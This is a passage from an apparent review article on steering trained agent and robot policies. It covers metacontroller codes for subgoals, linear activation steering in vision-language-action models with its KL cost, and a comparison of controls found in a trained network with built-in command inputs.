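−log p(recorded action) + α · KL(proposal distribution, standard normal distribution).

The first term favours codes that help the base model predict the recorded actions. The second is a penalty that grows with the information in each proposal. While the switch is at 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can be pure noise, which incurs no penalty. It is therefore efficient to send an informative code only when the agent changes its subgoal.

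The trained switch was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it turned on when the subgoal changed, with timing that Kobayashi and colleagues call "essentially perfect". This depended on freezing the base model. When they trained both networks together, the switch usually turned on only once, at the start.

The codes matched the subgoals less well than the switching times did. The researchers let the Ant run with random codes, noted which code was active when it reached each colour, and reused those codes in new layouts. Inserting a code for blue at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes affect where the Ant goes, but they don't reliably send it to a chosen colour.

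An operator would also have to watch the Ant to learn what a code does. The training objective doesn't link any of the eight numbers to a colour, so together they are closer to a context code than to a set of interpretable controls.

An algorithm could use the codes much better. Each task gave a single reward, only after the whole sequence was completed, which in the grid version meant six subgoals in a row. Choosing its own actions, the base model succeeded roughly once in a million attempts. If each code reliably produced one of the four subgoals, picking codes at random would get all six right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

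For this stage, the researchers replaced the encoder with a new policy that chooses a code whenever the switch turns on. They trained only this policy, by reinforcement learning, and it reached a high success rate. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- fine-tuning the base model's own actions;
- CompILE, an earlier method for finding subtasks in recordings;
- a metacontroller trained together with the base model;
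- a metacontroller that chose a new code at every step.

The last of these started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. Holding a code for many steps therefore seems to help the learner both explore and work out which choices earned the reward. All the tasks consisted of subgoals by design, so the metacontroller had a clear structure to find. The metacontroller also needed cleaner recordings than the base model did.

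### What linear steering changes in a robot arm, and what it costs

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They are expensive to retrain, so steering their activations is attractive. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which adding a vector to the activations must change a physical quantity in the intended direction.

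Let ψ(u) be the value of some quantity, such as a mug's height, after the robot carries out a short sequence of actions u. The theory assumes that

- the robot's motion is linear in the action and varies smoothly enough with the state to have a convergent power series;
- actions are bounded and the sequence is short;
- a linear probe on the activations predicts ψ(u) exactly for every possible sequence;
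- the policy chooses sequences at random from an exponential family, a standard type of probability distribution, with the activations as its parameters.

The first two assumptions ensure that some representation makes such a probe as accurate as desired. The last two give the steering result. Adding α times the right vector changes the policy from π₀ to

π_α(u) ∝ π₀(u) · exp(α · ψ(u)).

Steering makes sequences that lead to a higher ψ more likely. The average of ψ rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of ψ(u) under the steered policy, and because a variance is never negative, the average can't fall as α increases. However, this steering only changes the probabilities of sequences the policy might already choose. If all of those sequences lead to the same value of ψ, the variance is zero and steering has no effect.

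In a small simulation, a moving vehicle chose among 671 action sequences, and the researchers steered it sideways. They measured how much this changed the policy using the KL divergence from the unsteered policy, which is 0 if the action probabilities haven't changed.

| α | Average sideways movement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.255 | 0.98 |

Doubling α almost doubled the movement but made the departure from normal behaviour 3.6 times as large. The movement levelled off at 0.688 for large α, when the policy almost always chose the most extreme sequences.

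The theorem does not cover OpenVLA-OFT, the pretrained model that the researchers tested next, because the model always chooses the same actions in a given state. The theorem also assumes smoothness, which rules out the abrupt changes that occur when a gripper touches a mug. The researchers therefore tested the model empirically, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. They edited the activations in its last hidden layer, which a small network called the action head then turns into eight actions.

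The experiment compared several directions for the edit. One came from an ordinary probe for a quantity's current value, and another from a probe for how the planned actions would change that quantity. A third also accounted for how the action head would respond to the edit. The table shows the median change in millimetres between the strongest negative and positive edits. Positive numbers mean the quantity changed the intended way.

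| Quantity | Current-value probe | Action-effect probe | Action-effect probe, through the head | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the white mug | −2.2 | +2.1 | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | −2.1 | +5.5 | +11.2 | −1.0 |
| White mug's approach to its plate | −11.3 | +7.6 | +11.9 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's approach to its plate | +3.5 | +9.2 | +12.2 | −0.2 |
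| Gripper's approach to the white mug | 0.0 | +5.3 | +8.9 | +0.2 |

The current-value probes predicted the mugs' positions with an R² between 0.58 and 0.97, but steering with them often changed the policy's behavior in the wrong direction, so decoding accuracy did not predict the direction of control. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may compensate for the apparent change in position, but they did not test this.

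The direction computed through the head raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test states. The researchers picked states where the choice of action mattered most, so this isn't a success rate for all states. Because the direction is a gradient of the predicted outcome, a small enough step along it is guaranteed to raise the prediction. The more interesting findings are that the predictions were accurate enough to match gradients measured in the simulator, and that the effect continued for edits of up to 4% of the activations' length.

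The computer has to recalculate the direction in every state, so this control has no single fixed setting. Only the small action head comes after the edit, so an operator might get much the same result by adjusting the arm's commanded movement. The experiment did not compare the two.

The researchers also steered the arm for 2.4 seconds, recalculating the direction each time the model planned new actions. In the episode they show, the gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm away when steered closer, and 20 cm away when steered back. Steering towards the other mug reduced the gripper's distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the arm still headed for the white one.

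The choice of layer may explain why editing one activation could change the maze network's destination while these edits did not change the arm's. The maze edit was about halfway through the network, which is also where Kobayashi and colleagues had the most success. The choice of object may already be fixed by the last hidden layer. The models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

Simple probe directions can work for some quantities. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) edited activations only when a linear probe's prediction left a chosen range, making the smallest edit that brought it back. In simulation and on a real arm, this kept the robot within the chosen limits more often while retaining task performance, and added about 1% to the computation. Bhardwaj and colleagues later used the same smallest-edit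 formula for task progress, without visible success. The difference may be because the features in the earlier study include movements the model is about to make, which are closer to its output than an estimate of progress.

### Found controls compared with built-in ones

Li, Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a four-legged robot to follow a turning command, then used a feedback controller to adjust the command until the robot faced the right way. They then set the command to zero and had a feedback controller adjust the robot's turning unit instead. The two methods had similar heading errors.

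This is encouraging for controls found in a trained policy, but the policy had already learned to follow a turning command, so the unit may just be part of how it carries out that command. The feedback controller would also hide an uneven response to the unit, because it keeps adjusting the unit until the heading is correct.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a robot arm's height and speed through ten neurons in the model controlling it. The model completed 71.4% of its tasks without steering, but as few as 1.8% under strong steering at a fixed setting. A feedback controller that adjusted the neurons at every step kept success close to the original level. A controller trained by reinforcement learning raised success to 73.9% when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed, but its reward included task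 success, so the gain may not come from better steering alone.

A built-in command is usually more reliable than overwriting a unit, because training rewards the policy for following the command while still doing its task. The original training doesn't prepare a policy for overwritten units. In the simplest example, the maze network, moving the cheese in the picture directed the policy better than editing the activations that track the cheese.

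Controls found in a trained policy can produce behaviour the designer never planned, such as a backflip in a robot that learned to move forward. Designing a separate reward for each such movement would take a lot of work. But researchers can't choose in advance which controls a policy will contain. A command input covers the range the designer trained it on, whereas the maze edits worked best near a route the network already favoured.

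Building in a control requires changing the inputs, and usually the reward, before training, while finding one requires a search after training.

| Study | What the search needed | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Peng and colleagues | Five episodes and measurements of each movement attribute | Choose the strength and combine units |
| Mini and colleagues | Activations from mazes with the cheese in different places | Inspect the channels by eye and tune the strength |
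| Kobayashi and colleagues | Clean recordings and a second trained network | Watch what each code does |
| Jeong and colleagues | 404 simulated states with 32 action sequences each, for one task | Name and measure each quantity |
| Babu and colleagues | A search for neurons associated with words such as "up" | Remove neurons with mixed meanings by hand |

*SteerAct (2026)* needs less specific labels. It uses recordings labeled by outcome to guide edits to a frozen model, aiming to improve the model's performance on a task.

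A control found in a trained network is also specific to that network. After retraining, the unit that controls turning may be somewhere else or may not exist, so the search must be repeated. A command such as (cos θ, sin θ) keeps its intended meaning, although the new policy may follow it better or worse.

The sideways unit is evidence that steering the walking Ant doesn't require a gating vector or even a direction input. Researchers could therefore add a condition to the comparison that Capone and colleagues have not yet run. Besides sweeping the direction input of an ordinary network, they could search its hidden units for heading and speed controls, then measure those controls over the same range as the gating vector.
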